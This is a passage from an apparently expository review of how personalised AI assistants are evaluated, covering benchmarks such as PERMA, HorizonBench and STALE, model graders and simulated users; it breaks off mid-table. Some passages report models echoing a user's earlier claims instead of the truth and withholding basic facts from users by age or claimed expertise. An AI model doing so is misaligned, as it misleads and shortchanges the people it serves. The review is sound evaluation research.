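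A model may also misstate facts without any pressure to agree. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that models given a user's history sometimes answer factual questions to match the user's earlier statements rather than the truth. The paper attributes this to overlap between the network's internal representations of preferences and facts, which means that adjusting to one disturbs the other.

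Leaving facts out can do as much harm as getting them wrong. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models how to stop smoking, introducing the user in twelve different ways. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Five of the six models gave fewer basic facts to people who claimed expertise than to novices. On average, Claude Sonnet gave experts 2.7 of seven kinds of fact and novices 4.2. It may have left out the basics because experts probably know them already, but a doctor who smokes and asks how to stop has asked for them.

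### Which parts of an answer may vary with the user

These faults have a common remedy, which is to let the user's preferences affect only some parts of the answer. Let z be the circumstances that bear on the correct answer, such as Ana's income and the size of the loan. Let F(x, z) be the facts that anyone in those circumstances needs in answer to question x. The assistant should then choose the response r that maximises

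The score of an answer r to a prompt x at time t is Σ_u b_t(u) R(x, r; u), provided that r includes F(x, z), contains nothing false, and mentions personal details only where they matter to the answer.

| Part of the answer | What it may depend on | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Length, order, tone and vocabulary | her preferences | six lines or two pages |
| Which facts apply | her relevant circumstances | how a lender treats her shift premium |
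| Whether a claim is true | the evidence only | fixed rates aren't always cheaper, whatever she believes |
| Mention of personal details | whether they matter to the answer | no "as a night worker" before a definition of interest |

The short answer that omits the early-repayment charge no longer qualifies. Mentioning the charge makes it a line longer, which might reduce its worth to 0.95 if Ana wants brevity. Its expected reward is then 0.62, still above the long answer's 0.60. Accuracy has to be a condition rather than another term in the sum, because otherwise a false answer could score highest if a user wanted agreement strongly enough.

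*Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (2026) also separates the two demands by requiring a response to entail both the correct answer and the relevant information about the user. This works for preferences that affect what an answer claims, such as which software to recommend, but not for preferences about length, because no statement about mortgages entails that Ana prefers brevity.

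Yousefi and colleagues tested a simple version of the remedy. They gave each model a short instruction containing a "factual floor", a list of core facts that every user should receive when relevant. The instruction left tone, wording and level of detail free. The gap between age groups in how often a model named prescription medicines fell from between 32 and 67 percentage points to 10 or less in all six models. Claude Sonnet's answers averaged 5.1 kinds of fact, up from 3.7. But Grok 4.3's average fell from 6.1 to 5.5 as its answers shrank to half their length, so developers would need to test such an instruction on each model.

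The experiment also shows why F has to depend on z. US guidance doesn't recommend these medicines for minors, so a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old shouldn't get identical advice. A good answer to the teenager might still name the medicines and explain why they aren't the first choice. The automatic scoring only searched for the names, so it couldn't distinguish such an answer from a recommendation. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a method that writes a neutral answer first and then adapts its presentation. If the neutral answer left out the user's age, the method would give the teenager and the adult the same advice.

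Developers can also try to train the constraint into the model. Demir and colleagues write H(Y) for the substance of a response Y, including its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone. If prompts x and x′ differ only in an irrelevant attribute of the user, they require

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

for every possible substance h. This is stricter than the rule for Ana, since it also covers tone, but they apply it only to race and gender. They wrote about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair as invariant (the answers should match), dependent (they should differ) or agnostic (either is acceptable).

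Ordinary reinforcement learning made their model more helpful but less consistent across the invariant pairs. One cause was that the reward model, the network that supplied the scores, could rate the same response differently when only the race or gender in the prompt changed. Their best method took the answers to both prompts, swapped the words that referred to the person, and scored both sets under the same prompt. Training then reduced any difference between the two sets' average scores. This kept the answers more consistent than ordinary training did, but no method fully preserved the consistency the model had before reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that the method works for preferences like Ana's, which should change the style of an answer but not its facts.

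Somebody also has to decide what belongs in F, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve contestable value judgments. Suppose Ana asks whether she should borrow more to live near her sister. The monthly payment and the risk of higher interest rates belong in F, and the assistant should state them even if she hopes to hear that the loan is affordable. But Ana's values determine how much living near her sister matters, so the recommendation can reasonably differ from one given to another borrower with the same income and loan.

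## How tests decide whether an answer fits

To test how often their assistant suits people like Ana, developers need a source for the right answer. Researchers use four methods, which differ mainly in what they take as the truth about the user.

| Method | How it would work for Ana's mortgage question | What counts as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among prepared answers | the assistant picks one of several written answers | the label that the test's designers gave to one answer |
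| Simulated user | a language model plays Ana and ends the conversation when the answer meets her listed preferences | the list of preferences in the model's instructions |
| Model grader | a language model scores the answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria | the rubric |
| Real person | Ana reads the answer and judges it | her verdict at that moment |

Only the last method involves the person whose state is u_t. In the other three, someone must write down what the user wants before the test starts.

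### PERMA's questions and options

PERMA, the benchmark behind the persona-consistency objective, has ten users from ten countries. Liu and colleagues took the users' demographic details from a dataset about real people and had a language model write the rest. The benchmark contains 808 events, each a conversation with an assistant, which together reveal 2,166 details of the users' preferences. One user, for example, wants a Radisson, Hyatt or Intercontinental hotel near the city centre, with free breakfast and a pool. In the test question, the user asks for help finding a hotel in Rome without mentioning any of these preferences.

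The benchmark tests each system at three points in a user's history: before the user has discussed the subject, just after the last relevant conversation, and at the end of the history, after many conversations about other things. Questions at the first point measure how well a system does without relevant information.

For each question, a language model wrote eight possible answers. Each answer either completes the task or doesn't, either fits the user's preferences or doesn't, and either sounds confident or expresses doubt. These three criteria give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and only the answer that meets all three counts as correct. For Ana's mortgage question, four of the eight might look like this:

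| Completes the task | Fits her preferences | Confident | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | explains in detail how to choose a mortgage (the correct option) |
| yes | yes | no | gives the same explanation, then adds that it may not be what she wanted |
| yes | no | yes | explains how to choose, but says she prefers fixed rates, which she never said |
| no | yes | yes | explains in detail what a mortgage is, but not how to choose one |

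In a separate test, the system writes its own answer and a simulated user replies. The simulated user has access to the preference labels and the relevant past conversations. It ends the conversation if the answer completes the task and fits the preferences. Otherwise, it sends a short correction and the system tries again, for up to ten turns.

| System | Correct option, one domain | Correct option, several domains | Satisfied at once, one domain | Satisfied at once, several domains | Satisfied within ten turns, several domains |
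|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 with the full history | 88.2% | 95.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini with the full history | 78.0% | 70.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini with MemOS | 81.1% | 73.2% | 54.8% | 30.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with plain retrieval | 70.2% | 68.2% | 46.1% | 20.4% | 74.5% |

On questions about a single domain, Kimi-K2.5, the best model with the full history, scored seven points higher than MemOS, the best memory system. Every memory system in the test used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, to write its answers, so this difference doesn't show that a full history is better than notes. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.0%, slightly less than with MemOS, a difference of about 13 questions that could be due to chance. MemOS's lead over plain retrieval is much larger, at about 46 questions.

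Human experts read the invented user's conversations and picked the answer that fitted that user best. They chose the correct option 97.75% of the time, which shows that the labels follow from the conversations. Because the experts weren't judging answers to their own questions, this result can't show whether a real person with the same history would want the labelled answer.

### How much can a system guess?

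A system that knows nothing about the user would get one question in eight right by choosing at random. But six of the eight options leave the task unfinished or express doubt, and a good model can often recognise these faults without knowing the user. If it rules out all six and guesses between the remaining two, it scores 50%.

The published results suggest that models did even better than this. The scores fit a total of 423 single-domain questions, 141 at each of the three points in the history. Kimi-K2.5 got about 373 right. Even if it answered all 282 later questions correctly, it must have answered at least 91 (65%) of the 141 early ones correctly, when the user had said nothing about the subject. Perhaps the invented preferences in the wrong option often look exaggerated, or earlier conversations about other subjects contain clues.

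Guessing makes the difference between the memory systems look smaller than it is. Suppose a system can answer a share k of the questions from its memory of the user and guesses between two options on the rest. Its score is k + (1 − k)/2. For MemOS, a score of 81.1% gives k = 62%, and for plain retrieval, 70.2% gives k = 40%. These figures are rough because GPT-4o-mini may not always rule out the other six options, but the 11-point lead could reflect a 22-point difference in the share of questions the systems can answer from memory.

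PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), guarded against this problem by removing every question that a model could answer correctly without the user's history. It has 20 user personas and about 6,000 questions, each with four options. The three wrong options sound reasonable but rely on outdated or irrelevant facts about the user. The best models at the time, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, answered about 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random choice. Newer models have since replaced them, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

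PersonaMem also has a version that applies the persona-consistency objective almost literally. Jiang and colleagues calculated the probability the model gave to the text of each option, instead of asking it to choose, and counted the most probable option as its answer. They corrected for length, and the limited list of options and the outside label avoid the objective's other main problems. However, the test still depends on the labels being right. Three people checked 90 of the questions and rated the labelled answer as the best response 90% of the time, so a system that scored much above 90% on such questions might partly be matching labels that people would disagree with.

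### When doubt counts as a mistake

PERMA's third criterion counts an answer as wrong if it ends by expressing uncertainty about the user, even if it completes the task and fits every recorded preference. This makes sense when a user has stated a preference clearly and often, because needless hedging is annoying, but it makes much less sense for Ana, whose history fits several different wishes. According to the figures in the previous section, her assistant would do best to ask what she wants.

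The criterion is hardest to justify for questions asked before the user has discussed the subject. A good assistant should be unsure at that point, but the instructions for writing the options make no exception for these questions. Liu and colleagues include them as a control, and for that purpose it matters little that the correct option can't be justified. But the questions also count toward the overall score, so a system that admitted its uncertainty would lose points.

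The test with the simulated user is fairer to an assistant that asks questions, provided that we measure satisfaction within two turns. An assistant that asks Ana how much detail she wants can't satisfy her in its first turn, but it can in its second. In the single-domain test, MemOS satisfied the simulated user within two turns 80.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for plain retrieval. The advantage of better notes had almost disappeared by then, because one correction from the user usually supplied whatever was missing. MemOS would still have saved some users from having to make that correction.

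Other researchers give a model credit for recognising that it lacks information. In *LongMP-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests memory of conversations with text and pictures, one question asks about the breed of a user's toy sheep. The user never mentioned it, so the correct answer is "Not mentioned." Questions like this need to be mixed with others, since a model could do well on them by refusing to answer anything. Qwen2-VL scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising missing information (4.6 against 4.1 out of 5), but lower for identifying what was true of the user at a given time (1.1 against 2.1).

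### Choosing a good answer and writing one

Some questions span several domains, such as planning a trip, which might involve the user's preferences about flights, hotels and restaurants. On these questions, the model using MemOS chose the correct option 73% of the time, but the answer it wrote satisfied the simulated user immediately only 31% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing from a list is considerably easier than writing an answer, and that accuracy on the options is not enough to judge a memory system.

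Multiple choice might be easier because the correct option already contains the relevant preferences, so it can lead the model to use a note it would otherwise have ignored, as Lu and colleagues suggest about PersonaMem-v2. The correct option can even compensate for poor notes. A model grader scored the notes that each system retrieved on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 means that important details are missing and 3 means that all the major preferences are there. On questions about several domains, the highest score was only 2.14, for MemOS. Guessing also accounts for some of the gap. The same rough correction as before lowers 73% to 46%.

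The simulated user's standard is also stricter, because an answer has to fit all the relevant preferences. An assistant that satisfies each preference 75% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy two together 56% of the time and four together 32%. These percentages are close to MemOS's results for one domain (55%) and several domains (31%). We don't know that the questions involved two and four preferences, so this doesn't explain the results. But it shows that scores can drop a lot even if the assistant handles each preference just as well.

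A real user might be less strict. Someone who asks for a hotel with a pool, free breakfast and a gym may be happy with one that has no gym but is in a good location. So the 31% doesn't estimate how many people would have liked the answers. It is still better evidence of what an assistant can do in practice than the 73%, because Ana's assistant has to write an answer without seeing a list of options.

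Plain retrieval also did better than MemOS by one of these measures. On questions about several domains, it eventually satisfied the simulated user 74.5% of the time, compared with 64.3% for MemOS, a difference of 16 conversations out of 157. It's unclear why MemOS does better at first but worse by the end. GPT-4o-mini may rely too heavily on organised notes and respond too little to corrections, but we can't tell from the overall results whether that happened.

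Developers of MemOS helped design the test. Three of the researchers who created PERMA work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, and all three co-wrote *MemOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Liu and colleagues published their code and reported the measures on which MemOS does badly. But people who develop a memory system are likely to write a test of the abilities they have worked on. MemOS sorts its notes into facts, explicit preferences and implicit preferences, and PERMA's labels also cover explicit and implicit preferences. This similarity might help MemOS, so its lead would be more convincing in a test by researchers with no connection to the company.

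### Does a model grader agree with people?

Researchers often check a model grader by having people score the same answers. Agreement is very high when the people and the grader use the same written standard. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), people and a grader used rubrics about individual users to score 2,830 pairs of answers, and they favoured the same answer in 97.5% of pairs. The grader gave the worse answers an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 from people, so it could rank answers well but scored the bad ones too high. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, people and a grader agreed on 95.7% of the criteria across 100 recorded tasks.

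The human raters in these checks were not the users. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two answers. The grader agreed with the majority 90% of the time. If nine students read Ana's persona state, they might well agree with a grader that she would like the two pages. But the students and the grader would all be wrong if her preference had changed and the record didn't show it.

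Suppose a rubric favours the real user's preferred answer in 70% of cases, and a grader follows the rubric in 97.5% of cases. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the rubric's, the grader will agree with the user in 0.975 × 0.7 + 0.025 × 0.3 = 69% of cases. A grader that always followed the rubric would raise this only to 70%. Most of the error comes from the rubric, and comparing the grader with other readers of the rubric can't detect that error.

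Graders agree less with people when people consider things that the criteria don't mention. For *Puda* (2026), a system for sharing personal data with assistants, eight people and a grader scored answers on how well they matched the user's preferences, whether they were pleasantly surprising and whether the user's data supported them. The grader's scores correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.53. The paper suggests that the grader kept strictly to the criteria while people also relied on unstated context.

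The best evidence about actual users comes from Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They built a research tool that infers a profile from papers the user has chosen, suggests ways to tailor a report on the scientific literature, and then writes the report. The tool did very well in tests with synthetic users and model graders; for example, the graders chose its personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. In an early trial, however, five real users liked both kinds about equally.

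In the main study, 21 computer science researchers used the tool to answer their own questions. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and parts of reports they judged. The other 27% included nine common faults that the automatic tests missed. Some profiles exaggerated how widely a statement applied to the user's work, and some suggestions were so narrow that they would have left out useful material. Other profile statements were accurate but unimportant to users, which would be hard to discover without asking them.

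Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four model graders could predict these reactions. For each fault, they matched every output a user had disliked with two the same user had liked, so a grader that always predicted "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. The graders saw the same material as the user, a definition of the fault and six examples, but none did significantly better than always predicting "liked".

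This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a grader in place of the user, although the test was hard because one of the two liked outputs was always the one most similar in style to the disliked output. The study also covers only one tool and one profession, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that graders trained on more examples might do better. Few researchers would notice the problem in their own work. Balepur and colleagues found 31 papers on personalisation at a major language-processing conference in 2025. Of these, 17 used model graders, and ten of those 17 checked the graders' reliability. Only two of the 31 ran studies with real end users.

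### Differences between graders

The choice of grader can greatly affect a result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three models check the same 28,402 responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. One flagged 42.1% of them, another 32.2% and the third 30.6%. But the difference between preferred and rejected responses went in the same direction for all three. Comparing two assistants using the same grader is therefore likely to be more reliable than estimating how often either one fails.

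Averages are also more reliable than individual scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's and graders' ratings of how models behave. For individual responses, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It was much higher when ratings were averaged for each model, though still poor for deference. A grader that can't recognise deference may mistake giving in to the user for serving the user well, although the study didn't test whether answers suited a user.

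In their study of Reddit users, Harry and colleagues found that reward models, which also grade answers, scored identical answers differently depending on the user's profile. Some models favoured users whom others penalised. A score should sometimes depend on the user, since six lines about mortgages may suit Ana and not Ben. But if one model raises an answer's score for a given user and another lowers it, they can't both be measuring how well the answer suits that user.

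If a reward model deducts the same amount from all of Ana's scores, her answers keep their ranking, and the deduction matters mainly when a developer compares her scores with Ben's. But if the profile changes whether the model scores the short or the long answer higher, the choice of reward model could determine whether an assistant learns to give her six lines or two pages. Scores for a single answer can't distinguish these cases, so developers need to test the reward model on several answers for the same user.

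### Does a simulated user behave like a person?

A simulated user can follow its instructions closely without resembling a real user. For *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), researchers read 2,317 messages in which a simulated user was supposed to give the assistant part of a task, and found that it gave the right information in 98.6% of them. This check matters because an assistant shouldn't fail a test when the simulated user has left out a necessary fact. But it doesn't show whether a real person would have phrased the request that way, or mentioned that fact at all.

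*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with people. 451 participants worked through 165 tasks with an assistant, and 31 language models played the user in the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too similar a style and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave consistently more positive feedback, whereas people made finer distinctions between aspects of quality.

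These faults probably affect PERMA too. Its simulated user is told exactly which preferences matter, states what is wrong in one to three sentences and continues for up to ten turns. Ana might close the window, or write "too long" without saying which parts she wanted to keep. The results after two or more turns are therefore probably higher than they would be with real users. The first-turn results don't depend on the quality of the corrections, but they could be too high if the simulated user accepts answers too easily, or too low if it enforces preferences that a person would give up.

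Training can make simulated users more realistic. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document and then rated its help. Trained simulated users read the same conversations and rated each turn. On average, their ratings correlated better with the people's ratings than did those of models that had only been told to act as users. This is the right comparison because the people were judging help they had received themselves. But each human rating covers one conversation, so a good match wouldn't show that a simulated user can reproduce how someone's preferences change over months.

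Some checks use people who also play a role. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine annotators read what a user had secretly meant by an ambiguous question and judged where that user would end the conversation. Their judgments can reveal whether a simulated user stops too early or too late. However, the annotators were told what to want, whereas Ana may have to read an answer before she knows how much detail she wants.

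### What a good result shows about a real user

An assistant that picks the correct option in a well-designed test can recognise the answer that a careful reader of the user's history would choose. One that satisfies a simulated user can write an answer that fits a list of preferences, perhaps after some help. A high score from a model grader shows that the answer probably meets the rubric. An assistant that lacks these abilities is unlikely to suit many people. But all three results measure fit to a description of the user, so we can apply them to Ana only if we have separate evidence that the description is true of her now.

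Her own judgment provides that evidence, though it has faults too. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Ana may like an answer better just because the assistant says it tailored it to her. She also can't account for information the answer leaves out, such as an early-repayment charge, so her approval doesn't show that the answer was good for her.

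A blind comparison would remove some of the effect of expectations. The assistant could write one answer with Ana's persona state and one without it, show her both in random order and ask which she prefers. Suppose she chooses the answer based on her persona state in 14 out of 20 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for her true rate is about 48 to 86%, so this result wouldn't rule out that the persona state makes no difference. Developers can get a more precise result by combining the choices of many users, but that only measures how well persona states work on average. Testing whether Ana's works for her would take many more of her own choices, and few people would compare two answers every time they asked a question. If she did so once a week, 100 comparisons would take almost two years, and her preferences could change before then.

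## Whether models notice that a preference has changed

Ana told her assistant that she had started working nights, but she didn't say whether this changed how much detail she wants. If it did, the assistant has to infer the change from the event. HorizonBench tests this on simulated users, whose preferences are known at every point.

### How HorizonBench works

Li and colleagues start with an invented user and a network of linked preferences, in which a change of diet, for example, can affect the choice of restaurants. Most life events don't change the preferences. For those that do, a language model invents the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. Further conversations, written to fit the user's preferences at the time, fill out a six-month history. The average history has about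 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens, about as long as a 400-page book.

Once 30 days have passed since the user last expressed a preference, the generator can add a request whose best answer depends on that preference. The model under test reads the history and chooses among five responses, which should differ only in the preference they fit. If the preference has changed, one of the four wrong responses fits the old one. The November 2026 version contains 4,245 questions about 360 users, and the preference has changed in 59% of the questions.

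One user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she finds stories and imagery comforting. By December, after a fire at the restaurant, a heritage award and other events, she is supposed to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The response marked correct is a three-step plan. A story about her walking to City Hall at dawn matches her earlier preference, and the other responses offer questions to reflect on, quick tips and sympathy. A real person might want a story after a breakup and a plan before a debate without having changed, so the label depends on the change written into the script.

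### What the scores show

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, with 52.8% correct. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. When the preference had changed, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong responses. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences were in the same direction for all 25 models.

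The scores below 20% result from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They showed each question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. If the five had guessed independently at random, about 33% of the questions would have passed. Only 9.4% did, so something about the correct response usually led at least one model to choose it even without the full history. The filter removed those questions and kept ones in which a wrong response looked better, so a model that relies on similar cues will do worse than chance. With a looser filter that required only three of the five models to be wrong, the best score was 73.7%. Because the scores depend on the filter, the 52.8% is not an estimate of how often an assistant would suit its users.

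Most errors also have causes other than a failure to notice change. Even on preferences that never changed, the models were wrong 72% of the time on average. For changed preferences, we can roughly estimate the share e of wrong answers that come from a failure to update. If these answers always pick the superseded preference and the rest are spread evenly over the four wrong options, then the share of wrong answers that pick the superseded preference is e + (1 − e)/4. That share was 29.2%, so e is about 6%.

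Even this small excess depends on which of three language models wrote the benchmark questions. On the questions by OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the superseded preference. On the other two sets, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what we would expect if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

The strict filter may also hide part of the effect, because it favours questions with another tempting wrong response, which attracts many of the errors. With the looser filter, 54.3% of errors matched the superseded preference, and the same calculation gives an e of 39%. That version uses a different set of questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the filter. But the headline figures aren't a good measure of how often models fail to update.

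### Giving the model only the relevant conversations

Li and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, using 200 questions about changed preferences. They cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

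| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose the old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Shortening the history from a typical 117,000 tokens to 5,300 didn't help either model, so finding the relevant conversations was not the main difficulty. Telling the models about the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini. When the models had only the relevant conversations, more than half of their wrong answers chose the old preference, which is much better evidence of a failure to update than the 29.2%.

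The result is less certain for Gemini than for GPT-6 Astra. Adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox raised Gemini's score by 4.6 points, so part of its 11-point gain may have nothing to do with the preference. The same sentence made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score.

Both models also made many errors after the user had stated the change (51% for GPT-6 Astra and 31% for Gemini). Some of these errors may have occurred because the responses didn't clearly express the intended preference. When each model read the responses one at a time and named the preference expressed in each, it gave the intended answer for only about 82% of them.

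The annotators who inferred the new preference from the conversation about the life event did much better than the models. Their majority choice was the intended one for 86.7% of the 60 questions, and for 83.3% of the 36 in which the event was the only evidence. On such questions, GPT-6 Astra got 20.2% right and Gemini 51.4%. The annotators' task was easier, because the wording of their question may have suggested that something had changed, and because they chose a short description of the preference, whereas the models had to recognise it in a full response.

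Unclear questions explain only part of the difference. On the questions where all three annotators agreed on the intended preference, Gemini got 76.2% right with the full history, but GPT-6 Astra got only 33.3%.

### Why searching the history doesn't help

Li and colleagues also replaced the full history with ten turns, selected by matching words, by similarity of meaning (with two different programs), or by taking the most recent. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the method. Ten turns is a small share of 4,300, and the searches also worked poorly. Word matching found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size.

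Such a conversation, like Ana's remark about night shifts, usually doesn't resemble the later question. The night shifts matter only if they changed how she likes to read, and the assistant would have to infer that possibility before searching for her remark.

Notes didn't help either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, which writes its notes before it sees the question, and 19.3% with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini also wrote notes from the relevant conversations, and were told to record any preference that had changed and why. Gemini's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 42.0%, and it chose the old preference more often. If a model doesn't recognise a change when it writes the notes, it may record the old preference as current and leave out the event that could have corrected the mistake.

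*DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark with 15 months of simulated activity, attributes over 93% of failures to what the memory system delivers rather than to the model that answers. None of the five systems it tested both kept the facts that stayed true and replaced the ones that changed. In HorizonBench, by contrast, delivering the right conversations didn't help. Both results can hold because a better memory system helps only if the model can draw the right conclusion from what it delivers, and HorizonBench makes that step unusually hard.

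### When keeping the old preference is the better guess

Models are arguably right to update slowly, because preferences are mostly stable. In Li and colleagues' study of 160 people, only 17.5% of events shifted preferences substantially, and any one related preference had about an 8% chance of such a shift. *PersonaMem-v3* followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of online behaviour and found that people kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded.

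If the chance of change is 8%, the odds are more than eleven to one that the old preference still holds. A change would be the more likely explanation only if Ana's remark were more than eleven times as likely from someone whose wishes had changed as from someone whose wishes hadn't. But people who start night shifts tend to mention it whether or not their wishes have changed. Even if the assistant were confident of a change, it would still have to guess the new preference. Keeping the January note is therefore a sensible first guess for a real user like Ana.

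Such caution can't explain most of the errors in HorizonBench, though. A model that remembered every original preference but never updated them would get all the questions about unchanged preferences right and all those about changed ones wrong. It would score 41.5%, higher than 22 of the 25 models, and it would choose the old preference whenever it was wrong. The models' actual errors are spread across all the wrong responses, and the models do almost as badly when nothing has changed. Caution is a more plausible explanation for GPT-6 Astra's choices in the shortened histories, where it picked the old preference 38% of the time.

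Li and colleagues can also reply that the 8% doesn't apply to their events. They instruct the language model to write one event "causally connected to ALL the preference domains" that are about to change. An event written to change a preference is much stronger evidence of a change than an ordinary new job is, and the annotators' answers show that people can usually see what it implies.

The reply is correct about the benchmark. A model that keeps the old preference after such an event has missed a change that most readers would notice. But the models had no information that the events were written this way, and a model that had learned from real people how rarely events change preferences would lose points for applying that knowledge. A high score would show that a model can infer what an event is meant to imply, which is useful, but not that it can tell which events in a real person's life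 have changed their preferences. A developer who trained an assistant on these questions might teach it to infer changes that haven't happened.

HorizonBench's conversations also differ from Ana's. About three quarters of them are for emotional support, collaborative storytelling or romantic interaction, and many of the preferences concern tone and style. We don't know whether the results would be similar for questions about money.

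### Outdated facts about the user

*STALE*, from May 2026, tests a related ability. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an early statement and a later one that implies the first is outdated. In half of them, both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user lives in Seattle, then mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact indirectly affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The two statements appear in a history of 50 conversations totalling about 150,000 tokens.

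Each scenario has three tasks. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model that read the full history, and for CUPMEM, a memory system that STALE's designers built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The first score in each pair is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for indirect changes.

| Task | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a direct question about the old fact | "does the user still commute to the office by bike?" | 92%, 69% | 91%, 89% |
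| Reject a false assumption | a request for a new cycling route to work | 30%, 14% | 78%, 75% |
| Take account of the change in an ordinary request | how to get to a meeting at the office | 71%, 55% | 32%, 43% |

Gemini scored 55.2% overall, GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%, and most of the other memory systems scored below 10%. Gemini usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but it often accepted the same fact when a request assumed it was still true. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their test of linked notes.

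In one scenario, similar to Ana's, a user who normally sees friends two evenings a week starts a night-shift rotation and has only one evening free. LightMem, a memory system, found both facts when asked to schedule two meetings with friends. Its answer mentioned the night shifts but went along with the request, so the grader failed it. When asked whether the user could commit to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday, it correctly advised against it. In another case, LightMem found the new fact but ranked the old one higher and followed it. When it stored new information, it classified only 3.3% of the related old notes as needing an update.

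As soon as new information arrives, CUPMEM decides whether to keep an old note, mark it as outdated, replace it or record that the current state is unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly because it did much better on direct questions and false assumptions. CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are closest to how people use an assistant.

STALE has a serious weakness as a test of judgment, because every scenario contains a real change. A system that declared every old fact outdated would pass all the direct questions. Such a system would do worse on HorizonBench, where 41% of the questions concern unchanged preferences. STALE also estimates how long each change would last and asks its questions within that time, so it can't show whether an assistant would suggest cycling again once the leg had healed.

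*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), which compares memory benchmarks, finds that STALE does not describe a "correct-state control". Such a control would presumably give the model the user's current state, much as Li and colleagues' added sentence did. Without it, a wrong answer could mean that the model failed to infer the change or that it inferred the change but failed to use it.

Some scenarios also require the assistant to make bold inferences. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there, although a holiday would explain the scorpion just as well.

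Both benchmarks show that models can have access to evidence of a change and still answer as if nothing had changed, and that ordinary memory systems don't solve this. CUPMEM's notes improved scores in STALE, while the models' own notes lowered them in HorizonBench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks reward different things. In STALE, it is often enough to recognise that an old fact no longer holds, which an event such as a broken leg makes fairly clear. In HorizonBench, the model has to identify the new preference, so a note that only marks it as "unknown" would earn no credit.

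A later memory system illustrates how selective such inferences need to be. In a test on STALE's indirect changes, *TRACE* (2026) proposed 5,610 possible links between an event and an older note, and its checking step accepted only 385 (6.9%). It scored 39% on one measure, compared with 18% for the best rival. We don't know how many of the rejected links were real, but an assistant that acted on every possible link would make many unnecessary changes.

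### Whether to infer or to ask

Neither benchmark is designed to reward asking the user. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied when people want an assistant to ask. For each of 500 dialogues in five languages, three annotators chose the best reply. The user's preference was settled in some dialogues, put in doubt by later remarks in others, and replaced by new evidence in the rest.

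| What the reply does | Preference settled | In doubt | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
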